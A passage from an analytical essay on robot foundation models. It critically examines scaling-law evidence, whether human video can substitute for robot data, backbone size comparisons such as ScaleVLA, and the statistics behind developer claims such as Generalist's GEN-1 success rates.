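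Their revised version, *Neural Scaling Laws in Robotics*, covers 327 papers and concludes that performance improves notably faster with scale in robotics than in language. The first version, which covered fewer papers, also found this. It gives an exponent of about 0.07 for language models working on language, lower than its exponents for robotics. Its abstract says that exponents for robot foundation models "closely match those of LLMs in robotics", but those LLMs are language models that researchers use to help direct robots, and their scores come from robot tasks.

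Neither version shows that robots learn more from extra data than language models do. The language exponent describes prediction error, while the robotics exponents describe failed tasks. These measures can behave very differently even within one model, as GPT-3's sudden improvement at arithmetic showed. A fair comparison would use the same measure in both fields, either prediction error or task failure.

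Pooling the robotics results is also a problem because the papers cover tasks from manipulation to navigation, in simulation and on real machines, so the median may not describe any of them. On familiar tasks the median exponent for data was 0.38, so halving the part of the failure rate that data can remove would take about six times as much data. On unfamiliar tasks it was 0.23, and the same improvement would take 20 times as much. The figure for unfamiliar tasks also depends on excluding poor fits. If they are included, the exponent is 0.11, and the same improvement would take about 460 times as much data.

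Sartor and Thompson also left out the tenth of comparisons in which extra resources made performance worse or brought accelerating gains. They had reasons to think such trends would not last, but omitting the failures makes scaling look more dependable than it was. Their formula has three adjustable numbers, and many of the papers offer only a few data points, so a close fit to the remaining comparisons proves little. Xiaomi's exponent of roughly 0.3 is close to their median for data, but exponents vary so much between tasks that this could easily be a coincidence.

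### From prediction error to finished tasks

A robot's small errors can lead it into situations missing from its recordings. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011) worked out how quickly such errors can compound. Suppose a model makes a mistake on one step in a thousand in situations from a person's demonstrations, and a task takes 100 steps. If each mistake left the robot in a familiar position, it would average 0.1 mistakes per attempt. In the worst case, a robot that makes one mistake goes wrong on every remaining step, and the expected number of mistakes grows with the square of the task's length, up to ten per attempt in this example.

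Success rates on long tasks can also hide progress. A robot with a 1% chance of failing at each step will complete a 200-step task about 13% of the time. Halving the chance of failure to 0.5% raises this to 37%. But if the chance of failure starts at 10% per step, halving it leaves the robot failing practically every time. Real robots don't follow this arithmetic exactly, since some recover from mistakes, as Physical Intelligence's robot did when it put the second shirt back.

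Several experiments link lower error to higher success. Both measures improved with more pretraining in the GEN-0 and Xiaomi tests. *The Great March 100* reports a clear inverse correlation between action error and success on physical robots across three models. *RoboJEPA* (2026) reports a related result for world models, which predict how a scene will change. As the models grew and learned from more demonstrations, both their predictions and the plans that relied on them improved. In *EgoStudy* (2026), on pretraining with human video, lower error also went with higher success at three data sizes.

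*Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?* (Cowling, 2026), a single-author study from October, provides the most detailed evidence on the other side. The robot had to pick up a green ball placed with two red ones and drop it in a basket. Cowling trained four kinds of model on 12 to 200 demonstrations. ACT and Diffusion Policy learned the task from scratch, while SmolVLA and π0.5 were pretrained VLAs. Cowling measured the prediction error of 82 trained models on 25 held-out demonstrations and compared it with the results of 930 attempts on the robot arm.

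For every kind of model, more demonstrations brought lower error and higher success. But the error predicted success no better than the number of demonstrations did. Among models of the same kind trained on the same demonstrations, those with lower error did not succeed more often. This part of the test was weak, because most models had only ten attempts and their errors were often within a few percent of each other.

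With 200 demonstrations, the kinds of model with lower error tended to succeed less often (the rank correlation between error and success was +0.90). The version of Diffusion Policy with the lowest error in the study succeeded in only 3 of 110 attempts across all data sizes.

The robot's arm had stayed still in 96% of attempts. The demonstrations began with a pause, typically of nearly three seconds, before the operator moved, so a model that predicted no movement was often correct during those frames. On the robot, the same prediction kept the arm still until time ran out. Held-back demonstrations cannot reveal this failure, because the operator always moved eventually. When Cowling removed the pauses from the training data, success rose from 2 of 40 attempts to 34 of 70, although nothing in the prediction errors had indicated such an improvement.

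SmolVLA and π0.5 provide the fairest comparison, because Cowling scored both on predictions over the next 50 steps. ACT's score covered 100 steps and Diffusion Policy's only 24, which explains part of the reversed ranking, since movements further ahead are harder to predict. With 200 demonstrations, SmolVLA and π0.5 had almost the same prediction error, yet SmolVLA succeeded in 38% of attempts and π0.5 in 73%. In attempts where the arm started moving, the success rates were 71% and 73%. Prediction error was a good guide to success once the arm was moving, but it did not reflect SmolVLA's failures to start, which accounted for most of the gap between the two models.

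Cowling's result comes from one task on one arm, in dimmer light than in the recordings, and it concerns demonstrations of that task rather than pretraining data. Larger developers already guard against this failure. Xiaomi removed idle stretches from its post-training data, and Wu and colleagues cut motionless frames from the beginning and end of their recordings. The study doesn't refute the GEN-0 or Xiaomi curves, but it shows why comparing prediction errors is a poor way to rank different models, and why a test on held-back recordings can miss a failure that is obvious when the model runs on the robot.

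The measure plotted on a chart also matters. Diffusion Policy and models that use flow matching learn by repairing demonstrations that the training program has deliberately corrupted, and their training loss measures how well they do this. In Cowling's experiments, this loss on held-back data rose two- to fivefold during training, while the error in the movements themselves stayed level or fell by as much as 29%. Anyone who stopped training because the loss was rising would have stopped far too early. Generalist published both kinds of measure for GEN-0, and Xiaomi measured the error in the movements.

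Even prediction error can favor the wrong model. If people pass an obstacle on the left half the time and on the right the other half, a model can reduce its average error by predicting a path through the middle. Generalist AI therefore also measures how closely a model's sampled movements match recorded ones, using a statistic called reverse KL divergence. Of its eight pretraining datasets, the one with the highest prediction error on dexterity tasks had the second-best reverse KL score. Generalist says that models with this combination can benefit more from later reinforcement learning, in which a robot learns from the results of its own attempts. A company that chose its data by prediction error alone might therefore discard a better starting point for that training.

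### Where more data stopped helping

In some experiments from late 2026, adding more robot data eventually stopped helping. *Open-HumanWAM* (2026) describes a world-action model, which learns to predict future video together with the robot's actions. Its developers pretrained it on increasing amounts of robot data, adapted each version with 50 demonstrations per task and tested it on RoboTwin 2.0, a set of simulated tasks. When backgrounds, lighting and other conditions were randomized, the success rate rose from 59.9% with 2,005 hours of robot data to 71.0% with 8,475 hours, but was 70.8% with 14,618 hours. The developers attribute the plateau to a lack of variety in the scenes where people had teleoperated the robots. Adding nearly 46,000 hours of human video raised the success rate to 74.4%, so the plateau was due at least partly to the data rather than the model.

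*GE-Act 2.0* (2026), on another world-action model, reports no such plateau. In the tests on one robot, the zero-shot success rate in unfamiliar conditions rose from 17.1% with 300 hours of data to 22.6% with 1,200, 27.3% with 5,000 and 44.1% with 30,000. The experiment did not hold computing power constant, so the additional data may not explain all of the improvement.

| Experiment | Pretraining data compared | What the developers measured | Result with the most data |
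|---|---|---|---|
| Generalist AI, GEN-0 | Subsets of 270,000 hours | Prediction error on 16 task sets; success in blind robot trials | Both still improving |
| *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* | About 2,500 to 20,000 hours | Prediction error; success on four tasks in new places | Both still improving; 75% success |
| Wu and colleagues, LingBot-VLA | 3,000 to 20,000 hours | Success and partial progress on 25 tasks | Both still improving |
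| *GE-Act 2.0* | 300 to 30,000 hours | Zero-shot success in unfamiliar conditions | Still improving; 44.1% success |
| *Open-HumanWAM* | 2,005 to 14,618 robot hours | Success in randomized simulated scenes | Flat beyond 8,475 hours, at about 71% |

A plateau can also come from the training recipe. In Cowling's experiments, π0.5 succeeded in 28 of 40 attempts after 25 demonstrations and stayed near 70% with more. Cowling kept the number of training steps fixed, so with 200 demonstrations the model saw each recorded moment about one-seventeenth as often as with 12. The model may have reached its limit or needed longer training. The choice of which weights to train had an even larger effect. π0.5 succeeded in 4 of 110 attempts when Cowling trained only a small set of added weights, and in 130 of 200 when Cowling trained the entire part of the model that produces movement.

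Continued improvement does not make a field predictable either. A power law fitted to the failure rates in the first three *GE-Act 2.0* results would have predicted about 33% success at 30,000 hours, but the model reached 44%. Anyone who had used the smaller runs to decide whether to pay for the largest would have underestimated the gain by about two-thirds.

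## Experiments on what robots can learn from other data

A scaling curve is only useful to a company that can get more data, and robotics and language differ most in how easy that is. OpenAI could collect most of its data ready-made, but robot developers have to record most of theirs or find a substitute. If they can't do either at a reasonable cost, the method behind language models could work for robots but take far longer to produce useful results.

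### The 100,000-year data gap

Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at UC Berkeley, estimated this difference in a 2025 *Science Robotics* editorial, *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap”*. By his estimate, a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the training data of a large vision-language model. The largest robot dataset reported at the time held about one year of data, which a large team had collected by teleoperation in under a year. At that rate, he wrote, it would take 100,000 years to collect a ChatGPT-sized dataset for robots.

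The figure is only an order-of-magnitude estimate. The editorial applies it to text and images together, but in The Robot Report's *Why humanoid robots aren’t advancing as fast as AI chatbots* (2025) Goldberg gives the same figure for text alone. The figure also depends on which language model robotics has to match. At 250 words a minute, and with four tokens for every three words, a person would need about 15 million hours, or roughly 1,700 years without a break, to read the 300 billion tokens used to train GPT-3. A comparison with GPT-3 therefore makes the gap nearly 60 times smaller.

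Collection has also sped up. Generalist AI collects 10,000 hours of recordings a week, or almost 60 years' worth annually. At that pace, the company would collect 15 million hours in under 30 years, but 100,000 years' worth would take more than 1,600 years. Goldberg would not count all of these recordings, because some show people and he requires video paired with a robot's motion commands.

He had considered simulation and YouTube videos as substitutes and judged both inadequate. Simulation works well for robots that walk or do backflips, but handling objects involves friction and tiny deformations that are hard to model, and an error of less than a millimeter can make a robot drop a glass of water. YouTube holds about 35,000 years of video, but he doesn't expect anyone to recover precise finger movements from flat images in the foreseeable future.

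Goldberg expects general-purpose robots to arrive eventually, and he thinks the quickest way to get the data for them is to put more specialized robots to work. Ambi Robotics, which he co-founded, combines learned models with conventional engineering to sort packages. Its machines collected 22 years of data in four years while sorting over 100 million packages. Goldberg has a commercial interest in this approach, and Ambi's data has the same weakness as Levine's million welds, since a model trained on parcels will mostly learn about parcels. He proposes expanding gradually into neighboring tasks, as Ambi did when it moved from sorting packages to stacking them.

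### Hours and tokens

Goldberg's figure of one year was a fair description of robot data in 2025, but there are now much larger collections of recordings of people. *HumanScale* (Ma, Bi and colleagues, 2026) lists the main ones. The third column of the table below converts their hours into continuous playing time.

| Collection | Hours | Playing time | How developers obtained it |
|---|---|---|---|
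| DROID | 350 | 15 days | 50 people teleoperated robots over 12 months |
| AgiBot World | 2,976 | 4 months | Teleoperation of 100 robots |
| Physical Intelligence's data for its π0 model | Over 10,000 | Over 1 year | Company robots on seven platforms |
| Being-H0.5 robot data | About 35,000 | 4 years | Pooled robot datasets, including simulation |
| Egocentric-100K | 100,405 | 11 years | 14,228 factory workers wore cameras |
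| HumanNet | 1,000,000 | 114 years | Selected from video on the web |

Playing time is a poor way to compare these collections with text, because it ignores how much an image contains. By that measure, Generalist's 270,000 hours come to 31 years, against 1,700 years for GPT-3's data. If every hour contained 50 commands a second, with 16 numbers in each, which is roughly the format of Physical Intelligence's robots, the dataset would hold almost 780 billion numbers, more than twice GPT-3's count of tokens. But that count overstates the robot data relative to text, because one command barely differs from the next, whereas the next word in a sentence can be hard to guess.

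An hour of human video may not be equivalent to an hour of robot data. In 100-hour samples of each, Ma and colleagues counted about 45,000 separate movements in the human video and only 8,000 in the robot data. People took an average of 8 seconds per movement, while the teleoperated robots took 45, partly because they moved slowly and spent long stretches idle.

The 100,000-year figure also assumes that a robot model is trained from scratch, but the developers of a VLA may need to record only the data that the web lacks. Experiments can test how much data that is.

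### What video leaves out

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded the company that makes the Roomba vacuum, thinks video leaves out a large part of what robots need to learn dexterity. His September 2025 essay *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* argues that human dexterity depends on a rich sense of touch, which video doesn't record. A video of someone buttoning a shirt shows where the fingers go, but not how hard they press or what the person feels when the button slips. Brooks points to experiments in which people with numbed fingertips struggled to light a match.

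Brooks's objection is harder to answer than Goldberg's, because collecting more video would not add any touch data. The objection would be weaker if robots could infer enough about force from what they see, such as cloth stretching or a plug tilting against a socket. If Brooks is right, human video should improve large arm movements much more than fine finger movements, and robots without touch sensors should struggle most at the moment of contact.

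### Web knowledge in a robot arm

RT-2 was an early test of what a robot can learn from the web. In more than 6,000 trials, Google DeepMind compared it with its predecessor, RT-1, which had learned from the same robot demonstrations but was not built on a web-trained model. With objects, backgrounds and settings missing from those demonstrations, RT-2 succeeded 62% of the time, compared with 32% for RT-1. RT-2 could also act on ideas that were not in the demonstrations. For example, when asked to move a banana to the sum of two plus one, it moved the banana to the number three.

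But RT-2 learned no new movements from the web. Its physical skills came from the 17 months of recordings in Google's kitchens, and it had already practiced picking things up and moving them. Web training gave it a good deal of what language models know about the world, which it used to choose which object to pick up and where to put it. A description of wiping a table did not teach it to wipe.

### Human video as another kind of robot

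Robots might be able to learn new movements from people's hands. Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues (2025) tested this with Physical Intelligence's π0.5 in *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models*. They filmed people with cameras mounted on their heads and wrists, and used software to track each hand in three dimensions. They treated the person as one more embodiment, so the model learned to predict a hand's path just as it did a gripper's, with no special step to make the two look alike.

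For each of four tests, the researchers mixed three to five hours of human video with robot data from the most similar task. Only the human video showed the situation the robot would face. In one test, the robot data showed eggs going into cartons, while the human video showed people sorting eggs by color, which the robot then had to do.

| Test | What only the human video showed | Robot data alone | With human video |
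|---|---|---|---|
| Tidying a spice rack | The test kitchen | 32% | 71% |
| Tidying a dresser | The test room | 25% | 50% |
| Clearing a table | New objects, such as kitchen tools | 53% | 63% |
| Sorting eggs | Sorting by color | 57% | 78% |

The gains from human video depended on how much robot data the model had already learned from. Kareer and colleagues repeated the tests with models pretrained on 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the combinations of scene and task in their data for similar robots. At 0% and 25%, human video did not help. On the dresser, it still did not help at 50% and may have made the robot worse. Clear gains appeared at 75%, and they grew when the pretraining included other kinds of robot. Physical Intelligence's *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in VLAs* (2025) compares this to language models, in which some abilities appear only above a certain scale.

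The comparison is reasonable, even by Steinhardt's stricter definition of emergence, because a model that could not use human video became able to use it after more pretraining of the same sort. In the egg test, the clearest case, models trained without human video stopped improving after about 60% of the robot data, while models that also learned from human video kept improving. In models with little pretraining, images of hands and grippers produced quite separate patterns of activity. These patterns overlapped more with broader pretraining, which suggests that the model had begun to represent a hand and a gripper as versions of the same thing.

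Six levels of pretraining and four tasks are too few to show whether the change was sudden, though. Adding scenes and tasks also increased the amount of data, so the experiment can't separate the effects of variety and volume. The videos came from people who repeated each task on request and kept their hands in view of the camera, not from YouTube, so Kareer and colleagues tested a much easier version of the problem that Goldberg considers unsolved.

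Brooks's objection also still stands. The researchers found it too difficult to estimate how far a person's hand was open during contact, so the model learned gripping from robot data alone. Human video supplied the arm's path and the plan for the task. On two of the three tasks compared, it was nearly as useful as recordings from the target robot. On the third, clearing a table, the model scored 25% with human video and 65% with recordings from the target robot. Data from a different robot arm also helped on that task, but less than data from the target robot, so for the model, learning from a human hand may be much like learning from an unfamiliar robot.

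Human video is cheap to record and could help close the data gap, but in this experiment it became useful only after a company had collected a large and varied robot dataset.

### Human video against robot data

Ma and colleagues reversed the order in June 2026. They turned Wan 2.2, a video-generation model, into a world-action model, training one version on 5,000 hours of first-person human video and the other on 5,000 hours of data from many kinds of robot. They then post-trained both on 100 robot demonstrations for each of 15 tasks, and measured the error on those tasks and on 25 others left out of post-training.

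On the familiar tasks, errors were almost equal after training on human video (0.0067) and robot data (0.0071). On the unfamiliar tasks, the error was about 20% lower with human video (0.0204) than with robot data (0.0254). Adding more robot data brought no consistent improvement on these tasks, while adding more human video kept helping. Ma and colleagues attribute this to the greater variety of their human video, which covers homes, workshops and outdoor places, while teleoperated robots mostly stay at fixed workstations.

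Increasing the amount of human video from 100 hours to 5,000 cut the error on unfamiliar tasks by only 13%. If the error followed the power law that Generalist used, the exponent α would be about 0.035, little more than a third of the roughly 0.095 that Kaplan and colleagues found when they gave language models more text. Some of the error may be impossible to remove, which would make α look lower than it is, but 13% is still a small improvement for fifty times as much data.

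The paper's subtitle claims that human video "can outperform" real-robot data, but the evidence for this is weaker than the abstract suggests. The abstract reports much higher success on real robots. In those trials, the model pretrained on human video completed 92.5% of attempts with familiar objects and 90% with new ones, while the comparison model completed 40% and 0%. But the comparison model had no pretraining on either human or robot movement. Ma and colleagues never ran the robot-pretrained model on a physical robot, so they compared the two data sources only by flow-matching loss, a measure of error. In Cowling's experiments, that loss could rise severalfold while the predicted movements stayed as accurate as before.

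The datasets were also less closely matched than their equal length of 5,000 hours suggests. If the rates in the 100-hour samples held throughout, the human video contained more than five times as many movements as the robot data. The researchers kept the 25 test tasks out of the robot pretraining data, but they don't describe doing the same for the human video, which may well show people doing similar things. An hour of human video is still a better purchase than an hour of robot data, because it costs less and contains more movements. But the experiment does not show that a robot learns more from a person's movement than from a robot's.

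*EgoStudy* tested which movements improve with more human video. It kept robot data fixed at about 350 hours and raised the human video from 1% to 100% of roughly 1,850 hours. It did this for both a VLA and a world-action model, and measured errors in wrist position, wrist rotation and the fingertips separately.

On data from a physical two-armed robot, the error in wrist position fell by 20% for the VLA and 19% for the world-action model. Errors in wrist rotation and fingertip position showed no consistent improvement. This is what we would expect if Brooks's argument is right, but the researchers suggest that the cause may be small mistakes made by the software that estimates hand poses from video. These mistakes matter little when an arm moves across a table, but they can hide the slight turn of a finger. Better tracking would fix this problem without adding the missing touch data, so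 repeating the experiment with it would help to separate the two explanations.

The improvement in wrist position made only a modest difference to task success. In a simulated kitchen, the VLA's success rate rose from 38.3% to 43.8% and the world-action model's from 39.6% to 45.4%. Each model had 240 attempts, so either increase could be due to chance, though seeing an increase in both makes a real gain more likely.

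Variety seemed to matter more than volume. When the researchers replaced the mixed human video with a similar amount from a single collection, the error in wrist position was 2.8 to 5.7 times as high. Part of that increase may have come from the robot supervision, which they did not hold completely constant. Still, the result fits the plateau in *Open-HumanWAM*, which came from repetitive scenes. A million hours of video from a few factories might be much less useful than its length implies.

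### A larger model behind the same robot data

Developers can also keep the same robot data and start from a better model. *ScaleVLA* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, November 2026) tested this with vision-language models of 2 billion to 552 billion parameters. Each served as a backbone, the part of a VLA that interprets the camera images and the instruction. The researchers froze each backbone's weights and trained a new action head, the part that produces movement, on the same demonstrations each time. None of the backbones in the main comparison had learned from robot actions.

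The 552-billion-parameter backbone, from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, did best on average in all four sets of simulated tasks. On LIBERO-PRO, which changes the objects and surroundings of familiar tasks, its success rate averaged 45.1%, compared with at most 31.3% for the smaller backbones. It also needed fewer demonstrations. With 10 per task on one set, it succeeded in 87.8% of attempts, slightly more than a 2-billion-parameter backbone did with 50.

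The largest backbone did best, but scores among the smaller ones didn't rise steadily with size. On LIBERO-PRO, the best of the smaller backbones had 8 billion parameters, ahead of two with 32 billion that scored 30.1% and 22.8%. In RoboCasa, a simulated kitchen, every model from 2 billion to 32 billion parameters scored between 22% and 26% after 30 demonstrations, while the largest scored 30.7%. The largest backbone also belonged to a different model family and received more than twice as many tokens for each observation, so its advantage could come from size, better training or a more detailed view of the scene. Yu and colleagues trained each policy only once, so some of the differences may also be due to chance.

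The gap in their most striking comparison also shrinks with more training. With five demonstrations per task and 5,000 training steps, the smallest backbone scored 39.4% and the largest 77.4%. After 40,000 steps, the smallest reached 69.6%, while the largest had stopped improving much earlier. Much of the original gap came from differences in how quickly the models learned from the same demonstrations, and a developer could close most of it by training the smaller model for longer.

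Simulation limits what these scores can show. A simulator calculates contact and friction from simplified rules, and Goldberg says it gets both wrong. A robot whose backbone recognizes a moved bowl may do well in LIBERO-PRO without being any better at holding a slippery one.

Yu and colleagues therefore ran one test on a physical robot, which had to pick up a phone charger, pass it from one arm to the other and plug it into a power strip.

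| Backbone | Had learned from robot data | Charger near its usual position | Charger or power strip moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmos-Reason2, 2 billion parameters | No | 4 of 10 | 5 of 15 |
| π0.5 | Yes | 8 of 10 | 7 of 15 |
| DeepSeek, 552 billion parameters | No | 9 of 10 | 8 of 15 |

All the failures near the usual position came during insertion, when the plug touches the socket, which is where we would expect trouble if Brooks is right. But the largest backbone usually succeeded using three cameras and the robot's own joint readings, so some contact tasks need less touch sensing than he suggests. However, the robot had been trained on this one task with 171 full demonstrations and 132 recordings of insertion alone, and plugging in a charger is only a small part of what hands do.

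The smallest and largest models had almost identical action prediction errors, 0.0095 and 0.0094, but the largest succeeded more than twice as often near the usual position. More important for the data gap, the much smaller π0.5 came within one success of the largest model in both conditions. Training on robot data apparently helped a small model about as much as general training helped a huge one, though the test had too few attempts to show which helped more.

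### The Robot Olympics

Robot data looks harder to replace when the tasks are harder. The roboticist Benjie Holson proposed a "Robot Olympics" of household jobs that robots could not yet do, with bronze, silver and gold versions in five categories. Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) describes the company's attempt that December. The company adapted a model based on π0.6 to each task, usually with less than nine hours of new data. The robot used a key, washed a greasy pan and turned a sock inside out.

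On average the robot succeeded in 52% of attempts and completed 72% of the steps. Physical Intelligence then tried the same tasks with an ordinary vision-language model that it had trained on the new demonstrations but not on its large robot dataset. That model completed none of the tasks and averaged 9% of the steps.

Physical Intelligence concluded that large-scale robot pretraining was essential. It ran the test itself and didn't report how many attempts it made, though a difference between 52% and zero is too large to be noise. The choice of baseline is a bigger concern, because the company doesn't identify the vision-language model or give its size. The 2-billion-parameter backbone in *ScaleVLA* also lacked robot pretraining, yet it plugged in a charger four times out of ten. So a vision-language model can learn a precise task from demonstrations of that task alone. The Olympics result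 suggests that it struggles when the task is longer or less forgiving and it has only a working day's worth of demonstrations.

*Beyond Data Scaling* (2026) gives a more controlled estimate of what robot data adds. The researchers trained a vision-language model further on data from many robots, then compared backbones while keeping the action head, task data and amount of training the same. Changing only the backbone's weights raised scores by 7.6 to 21.4 percentage points. However, careless training on robot data can damage a model's general knowledge, because robot recordings show so few kinds of scene. Freezing the layers closest to the image and mixing in captioned pictures helped preserve that knowledge. Robot data was valuable in these experiments partly because the model kept what it had learned from other data.

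### Inheriting progress or repeating it

These results suggest that robotics may resemble language models because it is inheriting their progress rather than repeating their history. On the repetition hypothesis, robot models improve as developers scale up physical data, just as GPT-3 improved on GPT-2 with more text and more parameters. On the inheritance hypothesis, they improve mainly because developers build them on vision-language and video models that get better each year, and add fairly little to them to control movement. Both hypotheses predict that robots will do more each year, but their other predictions differ.

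| Situation | If robotics is repeating the history | If robotics is inheriting the progress |
|---|---|---|
| A newer backbone with the same robot data | Small gain | Large gain |
| The same backbone with much more robot data | Steady gains along a curve | Gains that soon level off |
| A model trained from scratch on physical data | Keeps up with the best VLAs | Falls further behind each year |
| Order in which abilities arrive | Roughly the order seen in language models | Recognizing objects and following instructions early, delicate contact late |
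| Language models stop improving | Robots keep improving as data grows | Robots slow down soon afterward |

RT-2 fits the inheritance column well because it could interpret new requests years before robots could reliably fold laundry. GPT-6 Astra, a general model that can drive a robot arm directly, fits it too. *EgoStudy* is a less obvious example. Its world-action model gained little from additional human video when it was built on a weaker video backbone, so how much the same recordings helped depended on what the model had inherited.

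The scaling curves for GEN-0 and Xiaomi's model are evidence against the inheritance hypothesis, because both models kept improving with more physical data. GEN-1, which Generalist trained from scratch, is also evidence against it. If GEN-1 keeps pace with models built on the newest backbones, inheritance can't be the main explanation. The Robot Olympics also count against a strong version of the hypothesis, which holds that web knowledge and a few hours of practice are enough.

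*ScaleVLA* varied both the backbone and the number of demonstrations in its kitchen tests, which allows a small direct comparison. With the 2-billion-parameter backbone from the paper's robot test, going from 30 demonstrations per task to 100 raised success from 23.2% to 42.8%. Keeping 30 demonstrations and switching to the 552-billion-parameter backbone raised it only to 30.7%. Making both changes raised it to 54.9%, a larger gain than the two separate gains combined. These were simulated demonstrations of the tasks being tested, not broad robot pretraining, but in this case more robot data helped more than a much larger backbone, and the larger backbone helped more when there was more robot data.

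## Developers' comparisons of successive models

In *ScaleVLA*, Yu and colleagues changed the backbone and kept the demonstrations the same, so they could tell how much the backbone mattered. Companies rarely do this when they release a new robot model. They usually change the data, the network, the training method and sometimes the robot at once, then announce how much better the new version is than the last. The claim that robotics is moving as fast as language models did rests largely on such announcements.

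### Conditions for a fair comparison

Suppose a company reports that its old model folded 60% of shirts and its new one folds 90%. The difference measures the model's improvement only if the company used the same tasks, robot, task-specific data and scoring for both models, and ran enough attempts with each.

Small changes to any of these can change the result substantially. A T-shirt lying flat on a table is much easier to fold than one crumpled in a bin, but a company can describe both tests as folding shirts. A better gripper can raise the success rate of an unchanged model. If the old model learned from an hour of demonstrations and the new one also practiced the task 600 times, the result reflects the practice as well as the model. Ten attempts with each model are often too few to rule out chance, as Cowling's repeated tests showed. If the company gives credit for each completed step,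 a robot that always stops one step short of finishing a four-step task scores 75%.

### GEN-0 and GEN-1

Generalist AI announced GEN-1 on April 2, 2026, five months after GEN-0. On three tasks, the company compared GEN-1 with GEN-0 and with a version of GEN-0 that had no pretraining.

| Task | No pretraining | GEN-0 | GEN-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servicing robot vacuums | 2% | 50% | 99% |
| Folding boxes | 13% | 81% | 99% |
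| Packing phones | 42% | 62% | 99% |
| Average | 19% | 64% | 99% |

The Robot Report's *Generalist introduces GEN-1 general-purpose model for physical AI* (2026) opened with the rise in average success rate from 64% to 99%, and credited the figures to Generalist. They are averages of only the three tasks in the table. Generalist also showed GEN-1 sorting auto parts into kits, folding T-shirts and packing blocks, but it gave no success rates for the older models on those tasks.

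The choice of tasks may exaggerate the gain. Generalist acknowledges that GEN-1 fell short of 99% on some tasks, but doesn't say how many. If Generalist picked these three because GEN-1 had mastered them, GEN-1's average was bound to be 99%, and the comparison would leave out tasks on which it improved only slightly.

Generalist doesn't publish the number of attempts behind these rates either. The gap on vacuums is too wide to be chance in a test of any reasonable size. On boxes, 20 attempts per model would have given about 16 successes for one and 20 for the other, a difference that could be chance. A rate of 99% suggests at least 100 attempts, which would make the difference on boxes unlikely to be chance too. But one failure in 100 attempts is still compatible with a true failure rate of about 5%.

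It is harder to tell what caused the gain. GEN-1 had more data and computing power than GEN-0, but Generalist also improved its pretraining and post-training methods, added reinforcement learning and human guidance, and changed how the model computes the robot's movements while the robot is working. The company says it is more accurate to call GEN-1 a system than a model.

A rough calculation suggests that extra data accounts for only a small part of the gain. Generalist's dataset nearly doubled between GEN-0 and GEN-1. With the exponent of about 0.3 estimated from Xiaomi's tests, that would have cut failures by about 17%, raising the average success rate from 64% to 70%. A larger training run could have added to this, and Xiaomi's exponent may not apply to these tasks, but reaching 99% from data alone would require a very different exponent. Generalist could settle this by applying GEN-1's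 post-training and inference methods to GEN-0's pretrained weights and repeating the test.

The rise from 19% to 64% is better evidence for the foundation-model approach, because Generalist was comparing GEN-0 with an unpretrained version of the same model. Generalist also reports that GEN-1 matched GEN-0 in some tests with a tenth of the task-specific data and fine-tuning steps. That would suggest a better pretrained model, but Generalist doesn't name the tests.

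Not all the progress since November 2025 came with GEN-1. The table uses the original GEN-0, but Generalist had already shown an improved version packing phones in a similar test, so some of the gain on that task probably came before GEN-1.

### Unbroken runs

Generalist also reports long runs in which GEN-1 worked without anyone stepping in. Even a run with no failures leaves some doubt about the failure rate, and a short calculation shows how much. If a robot fails with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, its chance of succeeding n times in a row is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

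(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

| Task | Run without intervention | Upper bound on the failure rate | Chance of such a run if 1% of attempts fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Folding T-shirts | 86 | 3.5% | 42% |
| Packing phones | Over 100 | 3% | 37% |
| Servicing robot vacuums | Over 200 | 1.5% | 13% |
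| Folding boxes | Over 200 | 1.5% | 13% |
| Packing blocks | Over 1,800 | 0.17% | About 1 in 70 million |

The 86 shirts don't establish a 99% success rate, because a robot that failed on one shirt in 30 could have folded them all. The 1,800 blocks are much stronger evidence and imply a success rate well above 99% on that task.

These bounds hold only if Generalist decided in advance which run to count. A run chosen afterward is weaker evidence, because any robot that works long enough will eventually have a good streak. A robot that failed on 2% of boxes, more than the bound in the table allows, would need about 2,800 boxes on average to produce 200 successes in a row. At GEN-1's speed of 12.1 seconds a box, that is under ten hours of folding. Generalist doesn't say how it chose its runs. Selection could not plausibly explain the block run, though, because a robot that failed 1% of the time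 would need billions of attempts to match it.

Counting only interventions also misses some failures. A robot could fold a shirt badly, put it on the pile and carry on without help. Consecutive attempts by one robot with one kind of box are little evidence of how often it would fail with different boxes or in another room.

Even a true success rate of 99% may not be enough, because failures compound over a longer job. If an order takes 20 such actions and the robot cannot recover from a mistake, it will complete about 82% of orders. To complete 99% of them, it would need to succeed at each action 99.95% of the time. Demonstrating that rate for a single action would take about 6,000 consecutive successes.

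### From π0 to π∗0.6

Physical Intelligence describes its tests in much more detail, which makes it easier to see how they changed. It released its first general model, π0, in October 2024. *π0* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2024) describes how the model was built on a vision-language model with 3 billion parameters and, after pretraining, fine-tuned on difficult tasks such as folding laundry from a bin and building a cardboard box. The model averaged more than half of the available points on every task, over ten attempts at each.

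The same paper includes a version of the specialist test. On simpler new tasks, the strongest models π0 was compared with were those trained only on the task being tested. After one hour of data on putting a plastic container in a microwave, π0 did significantly better than these specialists. After five hours, it did about as well. In this test, pretraining reduced the amount of task data the robot needed but didn't give it a lasting advantage over a specialist.

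The next model, π0.5, came out in April 2025 and was meant to work in unfamiliar homes. Black, Brown and colleagues (2025) compared it with π0 in mock kitchens and bedrooms that neither model had seen. They gave both models the same robot data and a similar amount of training, but π0.5 also learned from web images and from labels that divided long jobs into steps, and it used a different training procedure. π0.5 scored significantly higher, and the gain cannot have come from more robot data.

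Black and colleagues also varied the number of locations in their mobile-robot recordings, from 3 to 104, while keeping the amount of data each model saw the same. Scores generally rose with the number of locations, and the model trained on 104 did about as well in the test homes as a model that had trained in them. Models trained on the mobile-robot recordings alone, without the rest of the training mixture, did much worse, even when those recordings came from the test homes. The experiment is good evidence for transfer to new places, and its controls make it more informative than a comparison between two releases.

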